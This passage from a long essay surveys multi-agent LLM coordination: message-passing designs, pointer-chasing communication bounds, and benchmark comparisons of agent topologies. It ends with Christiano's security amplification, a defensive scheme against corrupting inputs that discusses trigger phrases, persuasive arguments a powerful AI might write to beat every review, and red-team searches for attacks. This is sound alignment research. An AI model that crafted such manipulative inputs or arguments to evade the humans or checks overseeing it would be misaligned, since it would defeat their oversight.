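Two helpers in a tree can each follow their instructions and still return parts that do not fit together. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argues against teams of agents for this reason. It imagines a manager that has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The manager asks one helper for the background and another for the bird. The first misunderstands and draws scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original.

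Sending both helpers the full request may prevent the misunderstanding, but the bird and the background may still have different visual styles. Neither the request nor the manager specifies a style, so each helper chooses one without seeing the other's choice. The manager learns of the conflict only when both parts come back.

In software, the conflict may be hard to see even then. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, give the example of one agent writing a lookup function that returns a list while another writes code that expects a dictionary. The two pieces merge without warning and then fail to work together.

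Yan concluded from such cases that agents should share the full record of their work, not just individual messages. He also concluded that designers should expect parallel agents to make conflicting decisions, because every action involves unstated decisions. He recommended a single agent working in one continuous thread, with a second model to compress the history of very long tasks. This chain avoids the conflict but loses the time that parallel work saves. He also considered letting agents resolve their differences through discussion, as engineers do, but thought that the agents of 2025 could not do this reliably. He based these views on Cognition's experience of building agents rather than a measured comparison.

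### Inboxes, shared files and shared thoughts

The simplest message between workers goes directly to one recipient. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two coding agents work on separate copies of a program, and a message from one appears automatically in the other's next prompt. Mediratta and colleagues instead gave each agent an inbox that it had to choose to open. An agent with an inbox can finish its reasoning without interruption, but it may read a message too late or not at all.

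Workers can also write to a shared file. In another of Mediratta and colleagues' set-ups, two agents could add to the file but not delete from it, so both could always read the whole conversation. A task board is a shared record with a narrower purpose. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) presents grite, a log stored with the code, through which agents coordinate their work. Without such coordination, agents may pick the same task or repeat a teammate's fix.

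In the closest form of contact, workers read each other's reasoning as it is written instead of exchanging messages. In *Group Think* (Hsu, Buffelli and colleagues, 2025), one language model runs several lines of reasoning, called thinkers, at the same time. Each thinker writes one token per step and can use every token written so far by any thinker to choose the next. If two thinkers start on the same part of a problem, one can detect the overlap and change course mid-sentence.

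Hsu and colleagues tested this on models that had no training for it. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B for lists such as 100 male names, N thinkers at first covered the list nearly N times as fast as one, but the advantage shrank as the list filled up. The instructions only told thinkers to avoid duplicates, but the thinkers divided the names among themselves by culture and region. On a shortest-path problem with five points, four thinkers on Llama-3.3-70B took half as long as one, which means they wrote about twice as many tokens in total.

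When each thinker had only a few tokens to write, thinkers that could not see each other's reasoning did about as well as a group that shared it. With more tokens or more thinkers, the isolated thinkers increasingly repeated each other's work, and the group that shared its reasoning did better. These results measure time as tokens per thinker, which assumes the hardware can run all the thinkers at once. They also count correct pieces found anywhere in the reasoning, so they do not show how well a group assembles a final answer.

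Hsu and colleagues describe Hogwild! Inference, developed at the same time, as a similar method. Its parallel lines of reasoning share a key-value cache, which stores the results of a model's processing of earlier tokens. In both methods, each thinker can read what the others write, so none has a small context. If four thinkers write 5,000 tokens each, each can consult all 20,000 tokens as well as the question.

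### Why one more round can replace a very long message

There would be little reason to let helpers converse if they could put everything their siblings might need into one message. A problem called pointer chasing shows how long such a message can get. Its "pointers" are numbers that the workers read, unlike the references in the previous section, which go unread.

Suppose workers A and B each have a table of 1,048,576 entries, and each entry gives the number of an entry in the other worker's table. They start at the first entry in A's table, follow ten references, and must find out whether the last one points to the first or second half of A's table. A looks up the first entry and sends B the number it finds there, which takes 20 bits. B looks up that entry and replies with the number it finds. After ten messages and 200 bits, both know the answer.

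Now suppose they may exchange only nine messages. Viola (2025), in *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma*, proves that workers with tables of n entries then need about n/8 bits if they must always be right. For these tables, that is about 131,000 bits, or 650 times as many as before. Strictly, the theorem concerns conversations started by B, the worker who does not hold the first reference. It also covers conversations that the other worker starts if they have one message fewer, because B could send a meaningless bit first.

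The workers must send more bits because one of them must now describe entries before knowing which one will matter, like the worker who had to record a whole guest list. B can do this by adding one bit per entry to its first message to show which half of A's table the entry points to. When A announces the ninth reference, both workers already have the answer. This takes about a million bits, so the minimum is between 131,000 and about a million.

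Allowing some errors does not remove the penalty. In *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination*, Mao, Yang and Zhang (2024) prove that workers who follow k references in k − 1 rounds, and may be wrong up to a third of the time, still need on the order of n/k + k bits. A 1991 method comes within a factor of about log n of this bound. The workers first exchange 10n/k randomly chosen entries from each table, then follow the references and skip a message when they reach an entry both already know. With 1,000 references and the same tables, they exchange about 1% of the entries, and the chance that 1,000 different entries all fall outside that 1%, leaving no message to skip, is about four in 100,000.

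That method takes about 440,000 bits, while a conversation of 1,000 messages takes 20,000. The extra round therefore reduces communication by a factor of at most 22, compared with at least 650 for ten references. *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (Fischer, Oshman and colleagues, 2025) shows that this reduction nearly disappears once k passes the square root of n, which is 1,024 here. Beyond that point, even workers with unlimited rounds need on the order of k log(n/k) bits, close to what k − 1 rounds require.

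These results concern the number of rounds, and a tree can also have many rounds. If a manager asks each helper for one report, there is only one round, so the reports must cover every entry that might matter. If she can keep asking, she can follow the references herself, as in k-hop reasoning, with ten questions and ten replies. Helpers who can message each other need only ten messages, so in this example the network halves the time. Letting each message depend on the last saves much more, and either topology allows that.

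### Routing messages through a common ancestor

A tree can imitate any network if managers forward messages between branches. If 100 workers each send 200 tokens through the root to a worker in another branch, the root has to read 20,000 tokens. Ten such rounds would total 200,000 tokens, enough to fill the context of the manager in the earlier example.

Middle managers help only if most messages stay local. Suppose the 100 workers form ten groups of ten, each with its own manager, and each worker writes to another at random. Of the 99 possible recipients, 90 are in other groups, so about 18,200 of the 20,000 tokens still cross the root. Each of those messages passes through three managers and takes four steps instead of the one a direct message would take. If nine in ten messages stayed within a group, the root would read only 2,000 tokens. But whoever forms the groups would have to know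 in advance which workers will need to communicate, and workers often make conflicting assumptions on tasks that nobody expected to be connected.

The root could read less by asking for summaries, although a summary of the work on the background might leave out the visual style that the other helper needs. It could also forward a pointer to each message without opening it. This removes the bottleneck, but the root can no longer notice that two helpers disagree or stop a message that would mislead its recipient. It could keep copies for someone to read later, provided that people can understand what the workers wrote. A tree that forwards everything unread gives its managers no more oversight of lateral messages than a network does, and delivers them more slowly.

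Current models also need help to use this route. Yan's later article, *Multi-Agents* (2026), describes a version of Devin in which a manager divides a large task among helpers and coordinates them. By default, helpers did not write messages for the manager to pass to other helpers, which Yan attributes to their training never having required it. Managers also acted as if helpers had information that only the managers had seen. Cognition had to correct both habits and was still working on them in April 2026.

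### What messaging achieved in coding teams

Khatua and colleagues wrote 652 tasks in which two agents add different features to the same program. The features are compatible, but they usually involve overlapping code. A pair succeeds if its merged work passes the tests for both features. Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent building both features.

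Messages reduced the number of conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate for any of the five models. Agents spent up to 20% of their steps communicating, which helped them agree on where each would work. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of attempts ended in a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But in one case, two agents carefully divided the lines of a file and still failed because they never discussed what values their code should use.

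Many failures happened after the necessary information had arrived. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed attempts by hand. In 42%, one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other acted as if it had not been told. In another 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and its partner could not check whether it had because the two were working on separate copies.

Mediratta and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, on two kinds of task. In complementary tasks, the agents have to agree on how their pieces will connect. In contradictory tasks, their requests require incompatible changes to the same code, although a careful programmer could satisfy both. Each request comes from a different person, so by default neither agent has information about the other's task. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the final code satisfied both requests, and the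 number of tokens used relative to one agent handling both.

| Arrangement | Contradictory: success | Cost | Complementary: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 1.00 | 86 | 1.00 |
| Manager with two helpers | 58 | 1.58 | 77 | 1.18 |
| Second agent starts when first finishes | 54 | 1.18 | 77 | 1.12 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16 | 1.17 | 57 | 1.14 |
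| Parallel, aware but unable to communicate | 26 | 1.14 | 60 | 1.21 |
| Parallel, free messages in a shared file | 20 | 1.42 | 63 | 1.43 |
| Parallel, agreed checkpoints in a shared file | 22 | 1.63 | 71 | 1.43 |
| Parallel, agreed checkpoints through inboxes | 32 | 2.23 | 77 | 1.39 |
| Parallel, with messages and a copy of the other's request | 56 | 2.74 | 83 | 1.31 |

With only 85 tasks, many of the differences between the parallel arrangements could be due to chance. The best result for messaging on contradictory tasks, 32%, is significantly above the 16% for agents unaware of each other, but not significantly above the 22% for a shared file. Six other combinations of models and coding tools, tested on 155 tasks, showed small but more consistent gains. On contradictory tasks, their average success rose from 19% without messages to between 24% and 28% with them.

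The agents' programming ability does not explain the gap. When Mediratta and colleagues let agents check their code against the official tests, one agent with both requests succeeded on 98% of contradictory tasks, while two parallel agents, each with the tests for its own request, succeeded on 38%. Adding the other agent's request to each agent's instructions helped far more on these tasks than a channel alone, which suggests the agents rarely used the channel to learn what they needed. The manager with two helpers had both requests from the start and did nearly as well on these tasks as one agent.

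### Full contexts, conflicting edits and waiting

In a network, the root no longer has to read every message, but if every worker needs all the information, each worker has to read every other worker's messages. If each of 100 workers broadcasts 200 tokens, each has to read 19,800 tokens from the others, and together they read nearly two million. Workers can avoid this by sending messages directly to those who need them, but only if they know who those workers are.

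Khatua and colleagues also tried larger teams on 46 tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Larger teams may have had more features to build, which would explain part of the fall. If each feature independently had an 83% chance of success, which gives 68.6% for two features, the expected rates would be 57% for three and 47% for four. The observed decline was steeper, though the experiment was small.

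Talking does not always prevent conflicting edits. In Mediratta and colleagues' tests, some pairs of agents agreed on a correct joint design but still failed, sometimes because each left the merging to the other and sometimes because they differed over details such as variable names or quotation marks.

Taking turns avoids simultaneous edits, but the second agent may overwrite the first one's work. This happened in 23% of hand-offs on contradictory tasks. Showing the second agent a history of the first one's edits raised the rate across both kinds of task from 15% to 30%. Agents who saw the history often treated the earlier edits as failed attempts at their own task and replaced them. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same code as part of the program and built on it.

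Turn-taking recovered much of the lost success while using about as many tokens as working in parallel without contact. Its main drawback is waiting. If each of 100 agents needs an hour, the last one starts after 99 hours. Checkpoints also cause waits, though shorter ones, because an agent that announces a change has to hear back before it can safely continue.

By April 2026, Yan had narrowed his objection. He reported that teams worked when several agents contributed ideas but only one changed the code. For example, Cognition has a second agent review what Devin writes. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, and about 58% of them are severe. The reviewer works best without any of the first agent's context, although Yan's 2025 rule was to share as much context as possible. Starting fresh gives it less to keep track of and makes it more likely to question the original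 instructions.

Yan still considered free-form networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction", and preferred a manager agent that divides the work and combines the results. He acknowledged that large teams of agents had built a web browser and a compiler, but said such projects have a simple test of success, which most software lacks. Cognition sells a product built on the design he recommends, and he did not publish a comparison with the alternatives. His list of unsolved problems includes how a helper can report a discovery that should change what the other helpers are doing.

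## What controlled comparisons of topologies show

Anthropic's comparison of its research system with a single agent did not hold the number of tokens fixed. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of topology in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by giving every arrangement the same model, tools, instructions and computing budget. Kim and Liu (2026) summarised the results for 180 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement under the same title. A later version of the full paper covers 260 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

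### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

The study compares a single agent with four kinds of team, normally with three workers each. Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a manager assigns tasks and reviews the results over up to five rounds, so the team is a tree with one level of workers. In a decentralised team, the workers read one another's answers through three rounds of debate, so the team is a small network. A hybrid team has a manager, and its workers also message one another. The study does not test a chain of workers.

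The table gives the single agent's success rate on five of the benchmarks and the relative change for three of the teams.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

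On financial analysis, the centralised team raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. One worker could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. The independent agents achieved most of that gain without exchanging messages.

Crafting has no such parts. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the item. A manager assigned the recipe lookup to one worker, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instantaneous and everyone could already see the inventory. The hybrid team had the smallest fall in crafting performance, at 39%.

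On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, independent agents did 2% better than a single agent and the centralised team did 19% worse. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks for this benchmark and 20 for the one on software faults, so a single score on either could be off by about 20 percentage points. Across all six benchmarks, using a team lowered scores by an average of 0.3%.

### Do stronger models need teams less?

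Kim and colleagues report that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. They call this their most robust result, but their statistics support it less firmly than that. The term for a shrinking benefit was no longer significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis accounted for having only six benchmarks. The term that stayed significant shows only that teams do better where single agents also do better. The 45% threshold did match the outcome in 15 of 16 cases on the two benchmarks with 20 tasks.

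They also tried three newer models on web research. GPT-5.2 solved 45% of the questions alone and 48% with its best team, a difference of three questions out of 100. Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. The best teams scored nearly the same, so the model that was strongest alone gained least. The study's formula predicted that the hybrid would be the best arrangement for all three models, but another arrangement scored higher each time.

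### Seventeen times the errors?

Kim and colleagues measure error amplification in two ways. The trace-level figure is an estimate, based on the tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The task-level figure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The last column below gives the task-level figure, calculated from the study's average success rates.

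| Arrangement | Success | Turns | Successes per token (single = 1) | Trace-level errors | Failure rate (single = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 0.63 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 0.35 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 0.32 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 0.20 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The independent team failed about 1.2 times as often as one agent, not 17 times, and the other teams failed about as often as one agent. Kim and colleagues' own task-level figure is roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level measure, which produced the figure of 17, is hard to interpret because it is highest for agents that never communicate and for which the study records no coordination failures. On its own, it did not significantly predict success once the analysis accounted for the other measures.

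A manager seems to catch some mistakes. Agents overlooked a fact established earlier at a rate of 8.3% in centralised teams and 24.1% in independent ones. These were ordinary mistakes, not ones caused by a corrupted agent.

The table also casts doubt on whether the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations and report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every arrangement. But the centralised team succeeded about as often as the single agent, with only a third as many successes per token, which implies that it used about three times as many tokens. The matching may have left out the tokens that agents use to read messages. If so, the comparison favours the teams, and the results where they did worse than the single agent are more convincing than those where they did better.

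### One agent against five designs

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* tests four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro) on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. It limits only thinking tokens, the ones a model writes before its final answer. A single agent gets the whole token budget, while a team splits the same budget among its agents. In the chain, a planner orders the steps, workers pass messages forward, and another agent writes the answer. In the tree, parallel workers get separate sub-questions. In the other designs, agents debate, take different roles, or answer separately before a judge chooses. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

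| Arrangement | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Chain | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Tree | 32.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Different roles | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| Separate answers and a judge | 28.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

With 100 tokens, no arrangement had room for useful reasoning. With 1,000, the single agent outscored every team. By 10,000, the designs whose agents all see the whole question had caught up, but the chain and the tree, which split the question between agents, were still about three to four points behind. Some individual results differed from these averages. For example, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% on the harder questions and the single agent scored 41.9%.

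Models did not have to use the full limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about twice as much visible reasoning in the chain as it did alone, yet the chain performed worse. When the experimenters removed the limit and tried successive versions of Gemini, both arrangements improved and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead.

The chain did better than the single agent when the text was badly damaged. With 30% of the tokens replaced at random, Qwen3-30B did better alone, but with 70% replaced, the chain was clearly better. When the text was instead lengthened with irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead.

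*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026) fixes the total number of model calls instead. After an automatic search for improvements to each system, a team led by a planner scored 1.5 points more than a single agent, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.80). With two to three times as much computation, the team only tied with the single agent.

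### Debate against voting

Many earlier studies compared a team with one answer from a single model, which gives the team more attempts as well as more discussion. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies to separate these two effects. A team beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage vanished when the single model could also make several attempts. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than baselines with several attempts or a matched budget.

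Results from Choi and colleagues, which the audit reanalyses, show how this happens. Across 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and five agents who debated were right 71.5%. But a majority vote on the five agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7%. The debate also uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers, if an answer is as long as the question and each agent reads the other four answers before a second round.

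Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of how discussion can lower accuracy. Suppose each round corrects 30% of the wrong answers and makes 15% of the right ones wrong. Accuracy then moves towards 30/(30 + 15), or 67%. Agents who start at 50% rise to 57.5% after one round, but agents who start at 75% fall to 71%. The model doesn't account for how many of an agent's peers are right, but it would produce a ceiling much like the one Kim and colleagues report.

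Debate can help more when each agent holds different evidence, because the messages can then contain new information. In one such test with an open model, debate beat a vote that used less compute. But it did worse than a version in which the messages had the wrong content, and worse than guessing among the four options. The agents received useful information in their messages but failed to use it.

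### Teams with an automatic scorer

The strongest evidence for teams comes from long tasks where a program can score every attempt. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave Qwen3.8-27B agents 12 hours each on 12 such tasks, including speeding up code for graphics processors and writing formal proofs. Agents in a team had no manager or assigned roles, but could post to a shared forum. The best of ten teams of ten agents beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and its average advantage across all 12 was 27%.

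Ten teams of ten beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried the larger team. They explain this with a formula for the expected best of N attempts, approximately μ + σ√(2 ln N), where μ is the average score of one attempt and σ its standard deviation. A hundred separate agents make the most attempts, but each has a low average. One team of 100 makes only one attempt, so there are no others to choose from. Ten teams make fewer attempts than 100 separate agents, but if team and agent scores vary equally, the teams have the higher expected best score once their average is about one standard deviation above that of a single agent. On one machine-learning task, it was 2.3 standard deviations above.

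Adding a manager who assigned the work made the teams worse. This conflicts with Yan's preference for managers, though he had already made an exception for projects with a simple test of success. The comparison held the model, the number of agents and the hours constant, but not the number of tokens. With a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, using teams helped less on tasks that were easy for it. At equal dollar cost, teams of the small Qwen model beat separate runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks.

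A tree can also make good use of a large budget. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs and proves them correct, dividing each proof into sub-goals for different agents. With GPT-5, giving more calls to one copy of this system worked better than running two separate copies, up to a budget of about 1,200 calls. For agents that worked sequentially, this was true only up to about 22 calls.

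### Changing only the connections

*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) holds the model, instructions and number of rounds fixed and changes only which agents are neighbours. In groups of 4 to 100 agents, only fully connected groups agreed consistently. Distance helps to explain this, because information needs 99 rounds to travel the length of a 100-agent chain. The experiment excluded chains that needed more than 40 rounds. Connecting all 100 agents to each other reduces the time to one round but requires 4,950 links.

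The number of links predicts cost poorly. *CypherMAS* (2026) tests how reliably 25 agents route messages. The task needs at least 624 transmissions in a chain but only 96 in a star, where every message passes through a central agent. Chains cost roughly ten times as much as stars. The 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 was cheaper to run in a star ($0.39) than the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was in a chain ($1.16). One chain run with GLM-5.2 took 1,248 transmissions, twice the minimum, and cost $12.80. Chains are expensive when information has to reach every agent, but cheap when work only has to move forward, as in the Towers of Hanoi.

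Changing the topology usually changes the amount of computation too. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) compares a chain, a star and a mesh on the same 12-step task with Qwen2.5-7B. The chain makes one call per step and the star makes five, so any difference in their results could come from the number of calls (12 against 60) rather than the topology. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) uses the same agents and the same final vote for every topology, but agents in its mesh answer twice.

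*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that teams of about eight agents use the fewest tokens per agent on software projects. Total token use still rises with every agent added.

### Agreement with the theory

In the theory of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, extra workers allow longer inputs in recall, save time in state tracking, and save no time in k-hop reasoning. Financial analysis resembles recall, since workers can search different sources with little communication, and teams did well at it. Crafting resembles k-hop reasoning because each step depends on the last, so the theory predicts that a team will save no time. It does not predict that teams will fail more often at crafting, but real teams did because their managers invented unnecessary tasks and their messages used up the budget.

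Real teams also communicate more than the theory requires. Computing parity takes about one message per worker, so doubling the team doubles the messages. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the number of turns grows with roughly the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling a large team more than triples the turns. The curve's prediction of 157 turns for ten agents is uncertain because they fitted it to averages over very different arrangements.

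Single agents also fall short of the conservation of size, under which one worker could match two in the same total number of steps. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, a single agent scored an average of 52.0 after 6 hours and only 52.7 after 12. Two agents who shared a forum for 6 hours, also 12 agent-hours in total, scored about five points more.

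## Whether small inputs keep attacks out

The teams in those comparisons faced hard tasks but no opponent. In that setting, small inputs seem not worth using, since they add workers and steps and often lower accuracy. Christiano accepted these drawbacks for the sake of security amplification, which is meant to make a group harder to attack than any of its members. His argument depends on several premises, some much better supported than others.

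### The argument from complexity

Suppose every question has a measurable complexity. The simplest attack on a single worker has complexity kᴬ, and questions too basic to divide have complexity k₀ or less. Christiano hoped that kᴬ is greater than k₀, which would make every basic question safe. A group that receives a more complex question keeps dividing it into simpler ones until no worker has to read a question of complexity kᴬ or more.

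Small inputs don't keep attacks out at the top of an ordinary tree, because whoever divides a question has to read it. If the question contains a corrupting argument, it corrupts her before she writes her first sub-question. Christiano therefore relied on meta-execution, in which workers handle even the original question through pointers and open only small parts of it.

One round of dividing may remove only a little complexity, so he proposed repeating the process with groups whose members are themselves groups. Suppose the simplest attack on one person has a complexity of 40, and each round removes 5. A group of people can then handle questions with a complexity of up to 45, a group of such groups up to 50, and after 100 rounds the limit is 540. Distilling each group into a model before building the next keeps the amount of work from growing exponentially. But the process removes only the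 weaknesses that came from the person, and the trained model may have new ones that need a separate remedy.

Christiano measured security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the system behave badly. The share of bad inputs matters less, because even a very rare one is dangerous if an attacker can find it quickly. He wanted each round to multiply the attacker's work. If every round doubles it, 30 rounds make an attack about a billion times as hard to find, whereas adding a day per round would add only a month. The method also needs a fairly secure worker to start with, and it probably can't help one who fails on a sizeable share of random questions.

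### When a sub-question is simpler than its parent

To define complexity, Christiano imagined picking questions at random. He might type a random string, ask about an event in his own life, or flip coins to choose a topic from a hierarchy, but he would not use any strategy meant to do harm. Half the time, he would instead pick a random question, imagine a group answering it, and take one of the sub-questions that came up. The complexity of a question Q is k(Q) = −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability that this procedure produces Q.

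With logarithms to base 2, a question with a complexity of 10 bits comes up about once in 1,024 draws. At most 10⁸ questions can each have a probability of at least one in 10⁸, so a set of 10⁸ inputs corresponds to a complexity of about 26.6 bits, and a set of 10³⁰ to about 99.7 bits. Complexity differs from length, so "When did the First World War begin?" may well be less complex than ten random letters, which carry 47 bits, even though it is longer.

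The measure also applies to an attacker who varies the wording. If 1,024 versions of an attack each have a complexity of 40, an attacker who picks one at random has a complexity of 30, because a random search is 1,024 times as likely to find one of the versions as a particular one.

Now suppose that answering any question takes N sub-questions. The procedure can reach a sub-question Q′ by drawing one of its parents, deciding to take a sub-question (which happens half the time), and picking Q′ from the N available. This gives

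µ(Q′) ≥ Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N,

where the sum covers every question Qᵢ that leads to Q′. The sub-question is therefore simpler than a given parent if that parent has less than 1/(2N) of the parents' total probability. In other words, someone who sees only the sub-question must have little chance of guessing where it came from. With 16 sub-questions the share has to be below 1/32, so each sub-question must discard about five bits of information about its parent.

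In Christiano's example, "When did [a] happen?" could come from "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?", "Was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?", or many other questions. The table shows how the number of possible parents affects the result if all are equally likely and each has a complexity of 40.

| Possible parents | Bits discarded | Complexity of the sub-question (at most) |
|---|---|---|
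| 16 | 4 | 41 |
| 32 | 5 | 40 |
| 64 | 6 | 39 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 35 |

If a worker asks "Is there a mistake in this argument?" and pastes in the whole text, she discards almost no information, because anyone who reads her sub-question can guess the parent question. To prevent this, she has to pass a pointer to the text or a fragment that could have come from many texts.

Even when every sub-question discards ten bits, getting from 100 bits to 26.6 at five bits a level takes 15 levels. With 16 sub-questions per question, the bottom level has about 10¹⁸ calls unless the system saves replies. Christiano thought the real situation was better than the formula suggests, because an attacker who behaves unpredictably adds to the possible parents, and a plainly simpler question may have a high probability for other reasons. But he was sure that his definition was not the right one, and he hoped for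 a better one. The formula gives a condition under which questions become simpler, but it does not show that people can always divide questions in a way that meets it.

### Searching 100 million questions

The premise that basic questions are safe is easier to test. Christiano imagined someone writing a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, which comes to roughly 200,000 questions a year, or two million for a team of ten. He expected that if the team made a little effort to think of dangerous questions, it would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as it would by picking questions at random. A year's work would then be equivalent to testing between 20 million and two billion random questions. At 50 times the random rate, it would be equivalent to testing 100 million.

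He concluded that people could easily test whether 100 million random questions contain an attack on a careful worker, by which he meant a thoughtful researcher briefed on every known danger. He said he would be surprised if they found one. If they did, he thought they could probably prepare the worker against it.

No such search can reach 10³⁰, which would take the team 5 × 10²⁰ years even at two billion a year. Christiano's unease about sets of that size therefore rested on judgment, as did his uncertainty about where between the two figures attacks would start to appear.

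Even at the smaller figure, a search that finds nothing leaves some doubt. An attack that comes up on average once in 10⁸ random draws has a 37% chance of being missed in that many draws. Tripling the number of draws reduces that chance to 5%.

Wei Dai doubted this kind of testing more generally, because any team of testers finds the kinds of weakness that its particular abilities allow, and an AI system with other abilities may find more. The testers also need a person to tell them which responses count as failures, and some disastrous responses may look normal to that person. Christiano aimed to defend only against attackers no smarter than the best AI that anyone could build with the available computing power, and said he had nothing close to a solution.

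Limiting workers to a small, fixed set of inputs addresses part of Wei Dai's objection. If a worker can receive only 10⁸ different inputs, even a brilliant attacker has to choose one of them. Testers can in principle test all of them without being brilliant, though they still have to recognise a bad response.

### A phrase, an argument and an intuition

Christiano tested the idea on three imaginary weaknesses. In one, a worker fails badly whenever she sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". The group has to protect her without discovering the phrase, since the attacker may be smarter than the defenders. If she can see at most two words at a time, she never reads the whole phrase. But she could see "not playing" and think of "solitaire" herself, and Christiano also considered a version in which merely thinking of the phrase makes her fail.

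The workers also write their own sentences as they work out what the input means, and an attacker could design an input that leads one of them to write the phrase. Christiano proposed that workers vary their wording at random, so that an attacker could not reliably make them write any particular unusual phrase. Reliability amplification would deal with the occasional case where a worker wrote one by accident. He conceded that nothing could be done for a worker who fails on a common phrase such as "one more".

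Unreasonably compelling arguments are harder to defend against. They convince people whether or not their conclusions are true, and a powerful AI system might be able to write one for almost any position. Splitting such an argument into words doesn't help, because at some point the group has to decide whether to believe it. Christiano suggested that workers ask whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], with all three hidden behind pointers, and then consider whether a series of such steps ought to convince anyone. If one step was misleading, the group could divide it further.

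Reviewing a summary of the steps can fail if the summary is itself misleading. An attacker might find an argument that convinces people and whose evaluation also looks sound when they review it, as does the review of that evaluation, and so on without end. Christiano called this a fixed point. If one exists, breaking the group is never harder than finding that argument, no matter how many rounds of security amplification the group goes through.

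He could not think of a plausible example, and wondered whether an argument that survives every review should count as an attack. That reply is only partly satisfying, because a fraudulent company's accounts could pass every audit if all the auditors followed the same mistaken standard, and the investors would still lose their money. He also thought it more likely that people would be unable to evaluate arguments in this abstract way and would have to go back to reading them directly.

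The last weakness is a broken intuition. People answer some questions immediately but cannot explain the answer or divide it into steps, and a few of these answers are badly wrong. For example, a thought experiment about simulations and torture might make someone panic. Christiano proposed asking about many random variations, looking for reasons to distrust the intuition, and treating the answer as one piece of evidence among others. These checks work if the failure depends on the question's wording. If the same intuition fails on every variation, the answers all agree, which looks like confirmation.

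Small inputs help more against attacks that rely on a particular sequence of words than against those that rely on meaning, because the group has to reconstruct the meaning before it can act. Christiano's evidence that abstract evaluation can work was a summer of experimenting with meta-execution, which left him more optimistic but produced no measurements. He suggested testing this directly by choosing a simple idea and seeing whether a person could make good decisions through meta-execution without ever encountering that idea, even when an opponent chose the inputs.

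He published this analysis in October 2016. He later wrote that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it had become clear that meta-execution could not work on its own. Interest then faded. A reader who later searched an online forum for AI safety research found only one passing mention of either meta-execution or security amplification in the previous three years.

### What a narrow view costs

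Wei Dai thought that a narrow view would make a worker less helpful, as well as weakening the translator's French. To divide a request well, a worker has to learn about the person who made it, notice ambiguous wording, and weigh the request against what that person would object to. A worker who sees only fragments would take requests too literally, without realising that they had another meaning.

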